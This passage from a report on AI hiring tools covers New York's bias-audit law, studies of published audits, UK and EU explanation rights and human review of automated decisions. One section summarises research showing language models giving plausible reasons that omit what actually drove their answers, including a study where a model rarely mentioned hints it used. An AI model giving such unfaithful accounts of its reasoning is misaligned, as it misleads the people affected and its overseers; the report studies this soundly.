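The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection describes an independent auditor as someone who exercises objective and impartial judgment. It excludes anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, and anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, even in a previous job. It also excludes anyone with a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company. The employer can still pay for the audit. Auditors don't need the city's approval, and the city keeps no list of them.

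The auditor should use historical data, meaning the tool's results for real applicants. The data can come from the company alone or be pooled from several employers that use the same tool. The company may rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The pool can mix different kinds of job. The city's guidance sets no minimum for the company's share of the data, so an employer that supplied 200 of a million records would apparently qualify.

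If there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, such as invented applications. New York City lets the auditor decide what counts as statistically significant and sets no standards for test data. The city's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides for auditors, asks only that the public summary explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. The auditor may not guess applicants' sex or ethnicity, so a company that never asked for them has to rely on test data or, in its first year with the tool, on other employers' results.

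### What the company has to publish

The auditor calculates rates and impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and the 14 combinations of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability. For a ranking tool, the auditor uses the median score as the cut-off.

Suppose 12,000 people applied for the company's New York jobs in 2025. Of these, 4,000 did not state their ethnicity, and the rest belonged to four groups. The ethnicity table on its careers page might look like this:

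| Group | Applicants | Scored above the median | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2,000 | 1,100 | 55% | 1.00 |
| White | 4,000 | 2,080 | 52% | 0.95 |
| Black | 1,200 | 540 | 45% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 800 | 360 | 45% | 0.82 |
| Unknown | 4,000 | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The company must also publish the date of the audit, the date it began using the ranker, and the source and an explanation of the data. An audit is valid for one year, after which the company must get a new one or stop using the ranker.

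Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. If the ratio for Black applicants were 0.30, the company would have to publish that figure, but the law would not stop it from using the ranker. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, and the published figure could help a rejected applicant to sue. Someone with experience at a vendor told the researcher Lara Groves that "everybody is scared" of publishing a ratio below 0.8. An employer that fears a lawsuit may find it easiest to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't cover its tool.

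The city does not appear to have changed the audit rules in 2026. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. In September, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still presented Local Law 144 as the city's "AI Bias Law". The Council held a hearing on a package of other AI bills on 5 October. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that several of the bills would require companies to meet standards that have not been written. Enforcement may change sooner than the rules. The law firm WilmerHale, in its alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), expects it to become more aggressive.

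### What researchers found in 116 audits

The city has no central collection of audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, auditors' websites and search engines. They found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024, containing 116 audits, each giving the results for one tool and one type of position. All the audits concerned hiring. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which made the complaint against Aon, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

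The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Nobody knows how many of the others use a tool the law covers, so this doesn't show that they broke the law.

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. When the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both were counted separately, 23% contained such a ratio, and none of these were by sex alone. In 41% of these cases, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern. A full audit has 23 rates, many of them for small groups, so some ratios would fall below 0.8 by chance even if a tool treated everyone alike. In *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite, 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8.

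Those figures leave out everyone whose race or sex the employer didn't know. They were missing from 83% of the audits, and in several they outnumbered the people whose details were known. The researchers therefore calculated how far the missing applicants could move each ratio. By their method, the ratio for Black applicants in the company's table would fall from 0.82 to 0.19 if all 4,000 people of unknown ethnicity were Black and scored below the median, and rise to 1.59 if all were Black and scored above it.

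With this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure takes the worst case for each group separately, although the same missing people can't belong to every group, and the researchers accept that the assumption is unlikely to hold. In a second test, they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else. In the company's table, 600 of the 4,000 would then be Black, and the ratio would lie between 0.55 and 1.15. Across the audits, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%, presumably including those that were already below 0.8. The missing data therefore leave many results uncertain, but they don't show that most tools fail.

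An auditor can narrow this range with little extra work by publishing the rate for applicants whose group is unknown. If half of all 12,000 applicants scored above the median, 1,920 (48%) of the 4,000 applicants whose group is unknown must have done so, which rules out the assumption that they all scored badly.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data; the researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. One audit used random numbers as applicants' scores, which puts about half of every group above the median and gives ratios close to 1 regardless of how the tool works. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

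When audits pooled data from several employers, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that had posted the report. Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain some of the same results. The law allows pooling, which could explain the overlap, but an applicant comparing two of these employers may be reading the same numbers twice.

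The auditors also interpreted the formula differently. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides every rate by the highest one. The causes were often technical, such as how an auditor combined results, but dividing by a lower rate makes a tool look fairer. If the company compared Black applicants with white applicants instead of Asian applicants, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.87 instead of 0.82.

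Other gaps made the reports hard to use. The researchers couldn't find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it, or the type of job in 62%. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some successors seemed to use data from the same period as the previous report, and some employers overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

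### What auditors say about getting the data

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. The calculations were simple, but getting the data was hard. The law requires the employer to obtain an audit but does not require the vendor, which often holds the records, to release them. Non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors also made the data harder to get. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what they needed. Another described clients who shared little data until the first results suggested a problem, and then gave full access.

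The rules also leave room for selective reporting. The auditor who had pressed the vendor said that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This auditor and others said they would never do so, so the interviews show only that selective reporting is possible. But interviewees did describe practices that break the rules. Some auditors guessed sex and ethnicity from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women, because half the population is, and applied the same split to the people it selected. This made the selection rates for men and women equal whatever the real outcomes were, so the audit could not have found a gap.

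Practitioners also disagreed about independence. Some early audits were done by another department of the same employer, on the theory that this made them independent, although the city's guidance excludes anyone who works for the employer. Some auditors also sold their clients advice on fixing problems, which others thought was incompatible with auditing. Two interviewees said this advisory work paid better than the audits. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no similar list of banned services.

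Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them submit any application to the tool and see the result without seeing how the model works. Auditors can then run counterfactual tests, such as changing only the name on a CV, which a table of past results doesn't allow. They can test the tool before the employer uses it on anyone, and the vendor can keep its code private. Black-box access doesn't reveal what the developers intended or whether they follow good practice.

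Cen and Alur also compare an audit with a court case, because in both the starting assumption determines who has to produce evidence. If the auditor assumes a tool is fair until there is evidence otherwise, a client that supplies only 60 records will probably look fine, since few gaps are statistically significant in such a small sample. If the auditor assumes the tool is unfair until there is evidence otherwise, the client has a reason to supply more records.

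### Audits that also cover governance and risk

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader kind of audit, called a criterion audit, that borrows from financial auditing. An independent auditor checks a tool against a public list of criteria and states whether it meets each one. All the researchers work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits.

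One audit framework for Local Law 144 has 14 criteria. Eight concern the impact analysis, including how the company chose its data, defined a good outcome and tested for statistical significance. Three concern governance and require the company to name someone accountable for the risk of disparate impact, define that person's duties and show that the person carried out those duties before the audit. Detailed requirements add that this person must be able to influence changes to the product. The last three require a written risk assessment that identifies and evaluates risks of bias.

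The company, not the auditor, carries out the analysis. The auditor first learns how the tool works and how staff use it, then reviews the company's documents and checks whether the evidence is true, for example by interviewing staff or watching them repeat a calculation. The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion and an overall opinion. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors judge more impartially when they haven't run the tests themselves. They accept that an auditor who does the testing may be less likely to approve a client's work without proper scrutiny.

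The risk assessment can expose a flaw in the impact ratios. Lam and colleagues give the example of software that shows candidates over several pages, so recruiters contact those on the first page far more often. Anyone checking the ratios needs to know this. Similarly, an auditor who learned that the company's recruiter stops after 50 CVs would question a ratio calculated at the median.

Even a broader audit can pass a tool under which one group does badly, because none of the 14 criteria sets a minimum impact ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor had declared that tools "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and they found no published report in which it had failed a tool. They cite BABL AI's audits of a model made by Eightfold, a recruitment software company. Clients whose tools fail may not publish the results, so the lack of published failures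 doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient. Lam and colleagues themselves warn of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to approve them, and say that little currently prevents it.

| | Local Law 144 bias audit | Criterion audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lower: one dataset and a few tables, which a vendor can commission for many clients | Higher: documents, interviews and checks on the evidence |
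| Comparability | The formulas are the same, but the data and comparison groups vary | The questions are the same, but the answers depend on the auditor's judgment |
| Access needed | The tool's results and applicants' sex and ethnicity | Also internal policies, risk assessments and staff |
| What a reader can conclude | How groups fared in the data the auditor received | Whether, in the auditor's opinion, the company met each criterion |

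### Whether a narrow test is better than none

Many people who work with the law think it is flawed but worth having. *Code & conduct* (2024), Groves's report on the same interviews for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing system. But some interviewees praised it for defining a measure at all, which few policies do. One, whose company helps employers prepare for audits, compared it to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. Others said the law had led clients to keep better records and adopt wider safeguards. An auditor recalled that the first obstacle was often a client asking whether an audit was worth the resources, so a more demanding audit might have put off more clients.

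Those interviewees mostly sell auditing or related services, so one would expect them to report good effects on their own clients. But their argument has some force, because a simple calculation is cheap, two auditors with the same data should get the same answer, and a lawyer or journalist can check it. A weak audit does harm if people mistake it for proof of fairness, as some vendors encourage them to do. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free from any bias, although the public version apparently didn't include the number of applicants in each group.

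The published audits also show that the test is less repeatable in practice than its supporters suggest. The city fixed the formula but not which records to use, who belongs in a pool or how good the test data must be. Stricter rules on these points would improve the narrow audit at little extra cost, since employers and vendors already hold most of the records.

Some of the ten recommendations from Gerchick and colleagues need legislation. They want a public website that holds every audit, a requirement to register an audit before using a tool, visible penalties, wider access for auditors, and agreed rules for declaring that a tool has passed. They admit that some proposals depend on unsettled research questions.

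An employer's contract with the auditor can require the report to explain where pooled data came from, give the rate for people whose group is unknown, and show the ratio at the cut-off recruiters use. It can also require the report to cover age and disability where the employer has the data, and to name the person who reviewed the results. Before anyone sees a result, the contract should specify which records the audit will cover, for example every application for every New York job between 1 January and 31 December 2025, and require the auditor to publish a reason for each exclusion. The employer can publish the report online in a machine-readable format, next to the previous years' reports.

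## Telling candidates about a tool and explaining its results

A published audit describes how groups of applicants fared, but an individual applicant usually wants to know whether software will assess the application, what criteria it uses and, after a rejection, what went wrong. Answering these questions takes three separate documents. A notice tells people about the tool before the employer uses it on them. A general account describes how the tool works and what can happen as a result of its output. An individual explanation gives the reasons for one person's result. Employers often treat a single privacy policy as all three, but the rules treat them separately.

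| | Notice before use | General account of the tool | Explanation of one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes, at least 10 business days ahead | Partly: the audit summary and information about the data | No |
| UK, solely automated decisions | Yes, when the employer collects the data | Yes: the logic and the likely consequences | Yes, with the decision, whether or not the person asks |
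| EU, solely automated decisions | Yes, when the employer collects the data | Yes: the logic and the likely consequences | Yes, if the person asks |

### What a notice has to contain

In New York, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the notice must also include instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation, such as a different test for a disabled applicant. The employer can put all this in the job advertisement or send it by post or email. It can also post one general notice on its careers page and start screening for any vacancy 10 business days later. This is easy to do, but a candidate who applies through a job board may never see the page. The employer doesn't have to tell candidates how much the tool affects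 its decisions, so a candidate can learn that software will assess "communication skills" without learning that nobody reads low-scoring applications.

*Transparency and safeguards*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment by the ICO, the UK regulator, lists what candidates should be told, including how the employer uses the tool to make decisions, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), a report on audits of vendors, adds the personal information the tool processes and any use of that information to train or test the software. Vendors should give employers the technical details they need to explain this, and the contract should say which company informs candidates.

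Spain has extended the idea to people who already have jobs. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) describes Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October. A company must tell each employee in writing that it uses algorithmic systems. If those systems feed into decisions on matters such as pay, hours, promotion or dismissal, it must also explain their criteria and operating rules. New staff must get this information before they start work. Existing staff can ask for it, and the company must answer within 30 working days.

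### A general account that people can use

The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) recommends that employers describe the type of information they use, why it is relevant, how the system processes it and how the result may affect the person. It advises against overly technical explanations of algorithms or code. Employers can put a short summary on the page where people enter their data, with a link to the detail.

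This guidance is still a draft. The ICO consulted on it until 29 May 2026 and will use it to prepare a statutory code of practice. In October the ICO was still collecting evidence on AI agents for that code, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

"We analyse your CV to assess your suitability" is true of almost every screening tool and is no use to a candidate. An employer can check its explanation by giving it and two CVs to someone outside the company and asking which CV the tool would rank higher. If that person can only guess, the explanation leaves out how the tool ranks CVs. For the CV ranker at the company with six offices, the explanation should also state the likely consequence, which is that no one will read a candidate's CV if 50 other applicants score higher.

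### The right to an explanation

Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, an employer that makes a solely automated decision must explain that particular decision, not just repeat the privacy notice. The explanation should name the factors that contributed and say whether the employer profiled the person and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. It must also tell the person how to challenge the decision. The employer has one month to respond to a challenge, or up to three if the request is complex.

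The leading EU case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

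The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy that right, because few people could follow either. It may be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

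The ruling covers all solely automated decisions, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. At the Dublin office, any of the 1,950 applicants whose CVs nobody read could therefore ask for an explanation. That may be true even if a recruiter glanced at the ranking. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can itself be the decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. British courts may take account of these rulings but don't have to follow them.

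Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it also covers decisions that a person makes using a high-risk system's output. The employer will have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Few applicants are likely to use this right before the Act's duties for employment systems start in December 2027. Data protection authorities will probably act sooner. *Automated Recruitment*, an article by the compliance company Privacy Track, reports that the European Data Protection Board's joint enforcement action in 2027 will examine automated decisions in recruitment, including candidates' access rights. Most US applicants have no comparable right, though some are suing the vendor Eightfold under credit-reporting law to obtain one.

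### Working out why someone scored low

Suppose Marta Zielińska applies for a job as a payroll officer at the London office. The ranker adds up points for three things on each CV, and the recruiter reads only the top fifty. Marta's CV scores 40 and the fiftieth scores 55, so the recruiter never reads hers.

| | Marta | Average of all 2,000 applicants | Average of the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll experience (10 points a year, up to 50) | 20 | 10 | 40 |
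| Payroll qualification (30 points) | 0 | 3 | 24 |
| Has used the company's payroll software (20 points) | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 17 | 79 |

**Feature contributions** show how much each fact about Marta moved her score away from a baseline. Compared with the average applicant, her experience added 10 points, her lack of a qualification took off 3 and her software skills added 16. That explains why she scored above average, which isn't what she asked. Compared with the top 50, her experience took off 20 points and the missing qualification 24, while her software skills added 5. Both lists are correct, so an employer that doesn't state the baseline can choose one that gives almost any impression it likes.

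Most models don't just add up points. The usual method for explaining their results, Shapley values, averages each fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added. If a model gives 30 points only to people who have both a qualification and some experience, the method credits each with 15. A candidate with neither might conclude that getting the qualification would earn 15 points, when on its own it would earn nothing.

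**Counterfactuals** describe a change that would have altered the result. Marta would have scored 70 with a payroll qualification, or 60 with two more years' experience, and either score would have put her in the top 50. This is the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested, and it is the easiest to understand. But there are usually several counterfactuals, and whoever writes the letter chooses which one she sees. Each is also true only of this vacancy. If the fiftieth CV scores 75 next time, Marta could spend a year on a payroll course and still miss the cut. Some counterfactuals are useless as advice, such as "without your 18-month career break you would have been recommended", although that one might matter in a legal claim.

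**Comparison with the job's criteria** sets each requirement beside what the tool found on the CV. It is accurate here because the ranker scores exactly those criteria. A model trained on past hiring decisions might not use them. Comparing Marta's CV with the job description would then be a second assessment, and the missing qualification may have had nothing to do with her score. For example, an applicant whom Amazon's abandoned tool marked down for the word "women's" could have received a sensible-sounding letter about experience that left out the real reason.

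### Why a language model's reasons may not be the real ones

When a language model gives a reason for a candidate's mark out of ten, that reason is also generated text and may not describe what produced the mark. An employer who pastes it into a rejection email could therefore mislead the candidate. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic planted hints in test questions and found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only about a quarter of the time. Developers have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may do better, but Roy and colleagues found a similar problem in hiring, where models'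 reasons for judging CVs often did not match their decisions.

An employer can get more reliable reasons from the model by asking for a separate mark on each criterion and combining the marks with a fixed rule. The last step then needs no interpretation, and the candidate can compare each mark with the CV. To check a counterfactual, the employer can add the qualification to Marta's CV and run both versions several times. If the score hardly changes, the qualification wasn't the reason, even if the model said it was.

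### The same candidate told badly and told well

A poor notice for Marta's vacancy might be one sentence in a long privacy policy:

> We may use automated technologies to support our recruitment process. For details, see our provider's privacy policy.

She can't tell whether software will judge her, and the link leads to a company that doesn't know how this employer uses the ranking. The ICO found a policy much like this, in which screening "may be automated". A better notice would appear beside the button for uploading a CV:

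> Software will rank your application by giving your CV points for payroll experience, a payroll qualification and experience with the software we use. It uses nothing else about you. A recruiter reads the 50 CVs with the most points. If yours is not among them, we will reject your application without anyone reading it. To check the ranking, we gave a recruiter 50 top-ranked CVs and 50 others picked at random, without showing the ranks. The recruiter would have interviewed 31 of the top-ranked applicants and 4 of the others. If you have a disability and would like us to assess you another way, you can email us before the closing date. We keep your CV and score for six months, and the software company may not use them for training. If we reject you, we will tell you why and how to challenge the result.

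After the ranking, the poor version of the rejection would be familiar to most applicants:

> Thank you for your interest. We received many strong applications and have chosen candidates whose profiles more closely match our needs.

The better version takes its figures from the ranker's records:

> We have not chosen you for interview. Software ranked 2,000 CVs, and a recruiter read the top 50. Your CV scored 40 out of 100 and the fiftieth scored 55, so nobody has read yours. You received 20 of 50 points for experience (two years), 0 of 30 for a payroll qualification (the software found none) and 20 of 20 for knowing our payroll software. With a qualification, you would have been in the top 50 for this vacancy. The score needed will be different for other jobs. If the software has missed something, you can reply to this email, and a recruiter with the power to change the result will read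 your CV and answer within a month.

Suppose Marta's CV lists a Polish payroll certificate, and the software recognises only British ones. She can see the mistake from the better letter, and correcting it gives her 70 points. Her correction also helps the company, because the ranker has presumably been missing every foreign certificate, which could amount to indirect discrimination. From the counterfactual alone, she would have thought she needed a qualification she already had. The software can fill in the figures for each person, so the employer doesn't have to write 1,950 letters by hand.

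### What candidates do with the information

According to a psychological theory described in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, applicants judge the fairness of a selection procedure by whether it clearly relates to the job, lets them show what they can do, is consistent, and comes with an explanation and respectful treatment. The British public seems to judge tools in a similar way. In the ICO's research on public attitudes, people were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs and warier of online behavioural assessments, whose link to the job is harder to see.

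People may behave differently when a job is at stake. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. Recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and applicants knew this.

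When applicants could choose between an AI interviewer and a person, 78% chose the AI. Those interviewed by the AI were about as likely as those interviewed by a person to accept a job offer and to recommend the company to a friend. They found the conversation less natural, and 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to speak to an AI, but only 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. They were also more likely to receive a job offer (9.73% against 8.70%). A person made every decision, so the experiment doesn't show whether applicants would accept being rejected by an AI. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study.

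Choosing the AI interviewer can count against a candidate, because applicants who chose it had lower average scores in language and analytical tests. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a later paper that used the same experiment to model what happens when employers notice this. In the model, if an employer treats the choice as information about ability, weaker applicants are worse off than under random assignment, even when everyone knows the choice counts. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain and the employer makes more poor hires. An employer that offers a choice of interviewer should therefore tell candidates whether their choice will affect their assessment.

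Applicants responded much worse to recorded interviews, in which they answer questions on a screen with no interviewer present. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised three kinds of technology job in the US and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. Compared with no interview, the recorded format cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, or 53%. Strong candidates dropped out too, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to finish. The live interview cut continuation by 17 points, but only 94 people were in that group, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 7 to 27 points.

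A follow-up with more than 600 people interested in the jobs suggested two reasons. Participants thought the recorded process was less fair, and they assumed the employer had invited more people to it, which made their own chances look worse. An employer could address the second reason by saying in the invitation how many people it has invited, although the researchers did not test this. The length of the interview probably matters too. In *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of applicants invited to a 30 to 40 minute AI interview completed it.

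These field experiments compared ways of interviewing, so they can't show whether Marta's letter would make her more likely to accept the result or to challenge it. The closest evidence comes from two studies by Zhou and colleagues (2026), described in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, in which applicants thought better of the organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. Appeals seem to be rare. Almost every employer the ICO asked said rejected candidates seldom queried a decision, and the regulator couldn't establish why. Candidates may be satisfied or may think a challenge is pointless. The low number of queries is weak evidence that the decisions were right, because someone who receives the poor letter has nothing specific to dispute.

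### Gaming, trade secrets and the burden on applicants

Employers worry that applicants who know how a tool works will game it. The ICO accepts that employers have to balance explaining a tool against preventing gaming, but says a useful explanation need not contain anything that would let people game it. This is too optimistic for a ranker as simple as Marta's, because a few rejected applicants could work out the whole points system by comparing letters.

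Candidates who know what a tool scores may change their applications to suit it, and the harm depends on how they do so. An applicant who earns a qualification becomes a better candidate, and an employer can catch an invented qualification by asking for the certificate. If adding the name of a payroll program to a CV is worth 20 points, the ranker is measuring words instead of skill, and keeping that secret only favours applicants who guess or pay for advice. The risk is greater for games and personality tests, where knowing which answers score well could make the results invalid. For these, the employer can tell candidates which trait was measured and how much it counted, but keep the scoring key secret.

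Vendors object that explanations expose trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet made this argument, and Austrian law supported it by generally denying access that would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Candidates seldom need the information vendors most want to protect, since a formula would not count as an adequate explanation.

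Under this compromise, applicants may not be able to check an explanation for themselves. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving the customer the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other people's scores so that she could do so. The Court of Justice did not require that much, so in a disputed case she may have to trust a regulator to check the explanation for her.

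The objection that information shifts work onto applicants is harder to answer. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which 155 students searched for the notices and audits that New York's law requires, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they found notices from 12, though many of the others may not use a tool the law covers. The students found the search slow and frustrating, even though they knew what to look for. An applicant who did find an unfavourable audit could do little except apply elsewhere, which few people looking for work are in a position to do.

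Employers can spare candidates most of this work by putting the notice on the application form and sending the reasons with the rejection, without waiting for a request. Even then, a candidate can point out a certificate the tool missed but can't discover that it ranks Black applicants lower, because she sees only her own score. Only the employer, the vendor or an auditor has the records needed to find that.

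## Giving human reviewers real power to override a tool

In the better letter to Marta, the employer promised that a recruiter "with the power to change the result" would read her CV if she replied. An employer can offer this kind of review after a rejection, or have someone check each result before it takes effect. Either way, the reviewer needs the power to override the tool, which means making a decision that differs from its recommendation, and a good basis for doing so.

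### What makes human involvement meaningful

The ICO's guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five conditions for human involvement to be meaningful, so that a decision doesn't count as solely automated. The reviewer should assess the decision while their assessment can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also be trained to understand how the tool works and where it fails, and should take into account the data behind the result. The ICO expects reviewers to meet these conditions for every decision about a person, and employers to record how they did so.

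Several common arrangements fail this test. Spot checks leave applications outside the sample unreviewed. Helping to design the tool or set its weights doesn't count as review, because it happens before anyone applies. A review after the rejection has gone out comes too late, although it may serve as an appeal.

Review also has to cover the people to whom the tool gives low scores. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who can see every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them. If the manager had weighed everyone's answers and CVs along with the scores, all the decisions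 would have had meaningful human involvement.

Reviewers can't take someone's answers into account without time to read them, so an employer that schedules 30 seconds per application will struggle to show that its reviewers did so. The ICO doesn't include time in its five conditions or set a minimum number of minutes. Reviewers can also have authority only on paper. A recruiter who disagrees with a low score can do nothing about it if the top-ranked candidates have already filled every interview place. The same is true in practice if the recruiter's manager treats each override as a delay.

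A court might look for similar evidence. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, lists the controls that led an Austrian court to doubt that a process was solely automated. Advisers were trained to make independent assessments, people routinely scrutinised the results and kept records, and the organisation moderated its decisions. The people affected could discuss the outcome and ask for an independent review.

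Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems such as hiring tools so that people can oversee them effectively. Whoever oversees a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. A separate article requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 does not require a person to review every hiring decision, so once these duties apply, an employer could meet them and still be making decisions that data protection law treats as solely automated.

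The ICO's conditions will carry more weight if they move from its draft guidance into its statutory code. UK courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, according to *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

### What it costs to review 10,000 applications

The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 833 hours, or four and a half weeks for five full-time recruiters. That is a little over eight hours per hire. If a recruiter's time costs £30 an hour, the total would be about £25,000, or £250 per hire. An employer that loses thousands of pounds whenever a graduate leaves early might think this worthwhile, although recruiters would still need to be available in the right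 month.

Five minutes may not be enough for a meaningful review in this example. The company uses a personality assessment because many applicants have little experience to put on a CV. A reviewer who sees only a personality profile has nothing to compare it with and can do little except accept it. For the reviewer to form an independent view, the company would need to collect something else from each applicant, such as a written answer to a problem from the job.

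Reading fewer of the rejected applications takes less time but misses more of the tool's mistakes. Suppose the tool sends the top 500 of 10,000 applicants to interview and wrongly rejects 200 of the other 9,500. Of these 200, 80 are among the 1,000 people just below the threshold, and the other 120 are further down because the tool misread something on their applications. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake they see, but real reviewers would probably miss some.

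| Method | Time at five minutes each | Mistakes found, out of 200 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 10,000 | 833 hours | 200 | Nothing in theory; in practice, whatever tired reviewers overlook |
| Read the 1,000 just below the threshold | 83 hours | 80 | Everyone the tool badly misjudged |
| Read a random 500 of those rejected | 42 hours | About 10 | Nearly all the individuals |
| Read on request, if 1 in 100 of those rejected asks | 8 hours | About 2 | Anyone who doesn't ask |

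Reviewing applicants near the threshold is popular because those are the closest decisions. It suits a tool that makes small errors, but it doesn't help an applicant whose foreign qualification the software failed to recognise, because that person may be thousands of places down the list.

Checking a random sample corrects few wrong rejections directly, but it gives the employer an estimate of the total that it can't get any other way. If reviewers find ten mistakes among 500 applications, the tool probably wrongly rejected between 100 and 350 people overall. The tool would have misread about six of those ten applications, and if three of the six applicants had a foreign certificate, the employer could correct the software and score everybody again. A sample can therefore help many people outside it, provided someone looks for the cause of each mistake while the vacancy is still open.

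The figure for review on request assumes that people with a good case are no more likely than others to ask for a review. A specific letter like Marta's should improve on that, but only if someone notices the mistake and thinks it worth writing.

Combining the last three methods would take an employer about 133 hours, a sixth of the time needed for full review. In the UK, the employer would still be making solely automated decisions about most applicants. The law firm DLA Piper expects many employers with large volumes of applications to accept this, because meaningful human involvement in every decision is hard to achieve. According to Shoosmiths, the 2025 reform also removes much of the incentive to involve a person before the decision.

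A large employer may serve applicants better by openly automating decisions and checking them well than by having a person nominally review every application. If a tool makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 applications, a recruiter who spends ten seconds on each application will work for about 28 hours and find few of the mistakes, and the company will believe that a person made the decisions.

### People who follow a biased tool

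Reading every application will not correct a tool's bias if reviewers adopt the tool's preferences. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether reviewers do this with 528 people who screened CVs for 16 high- and low-status occupations. In each round, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations on the CVs, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated their race.

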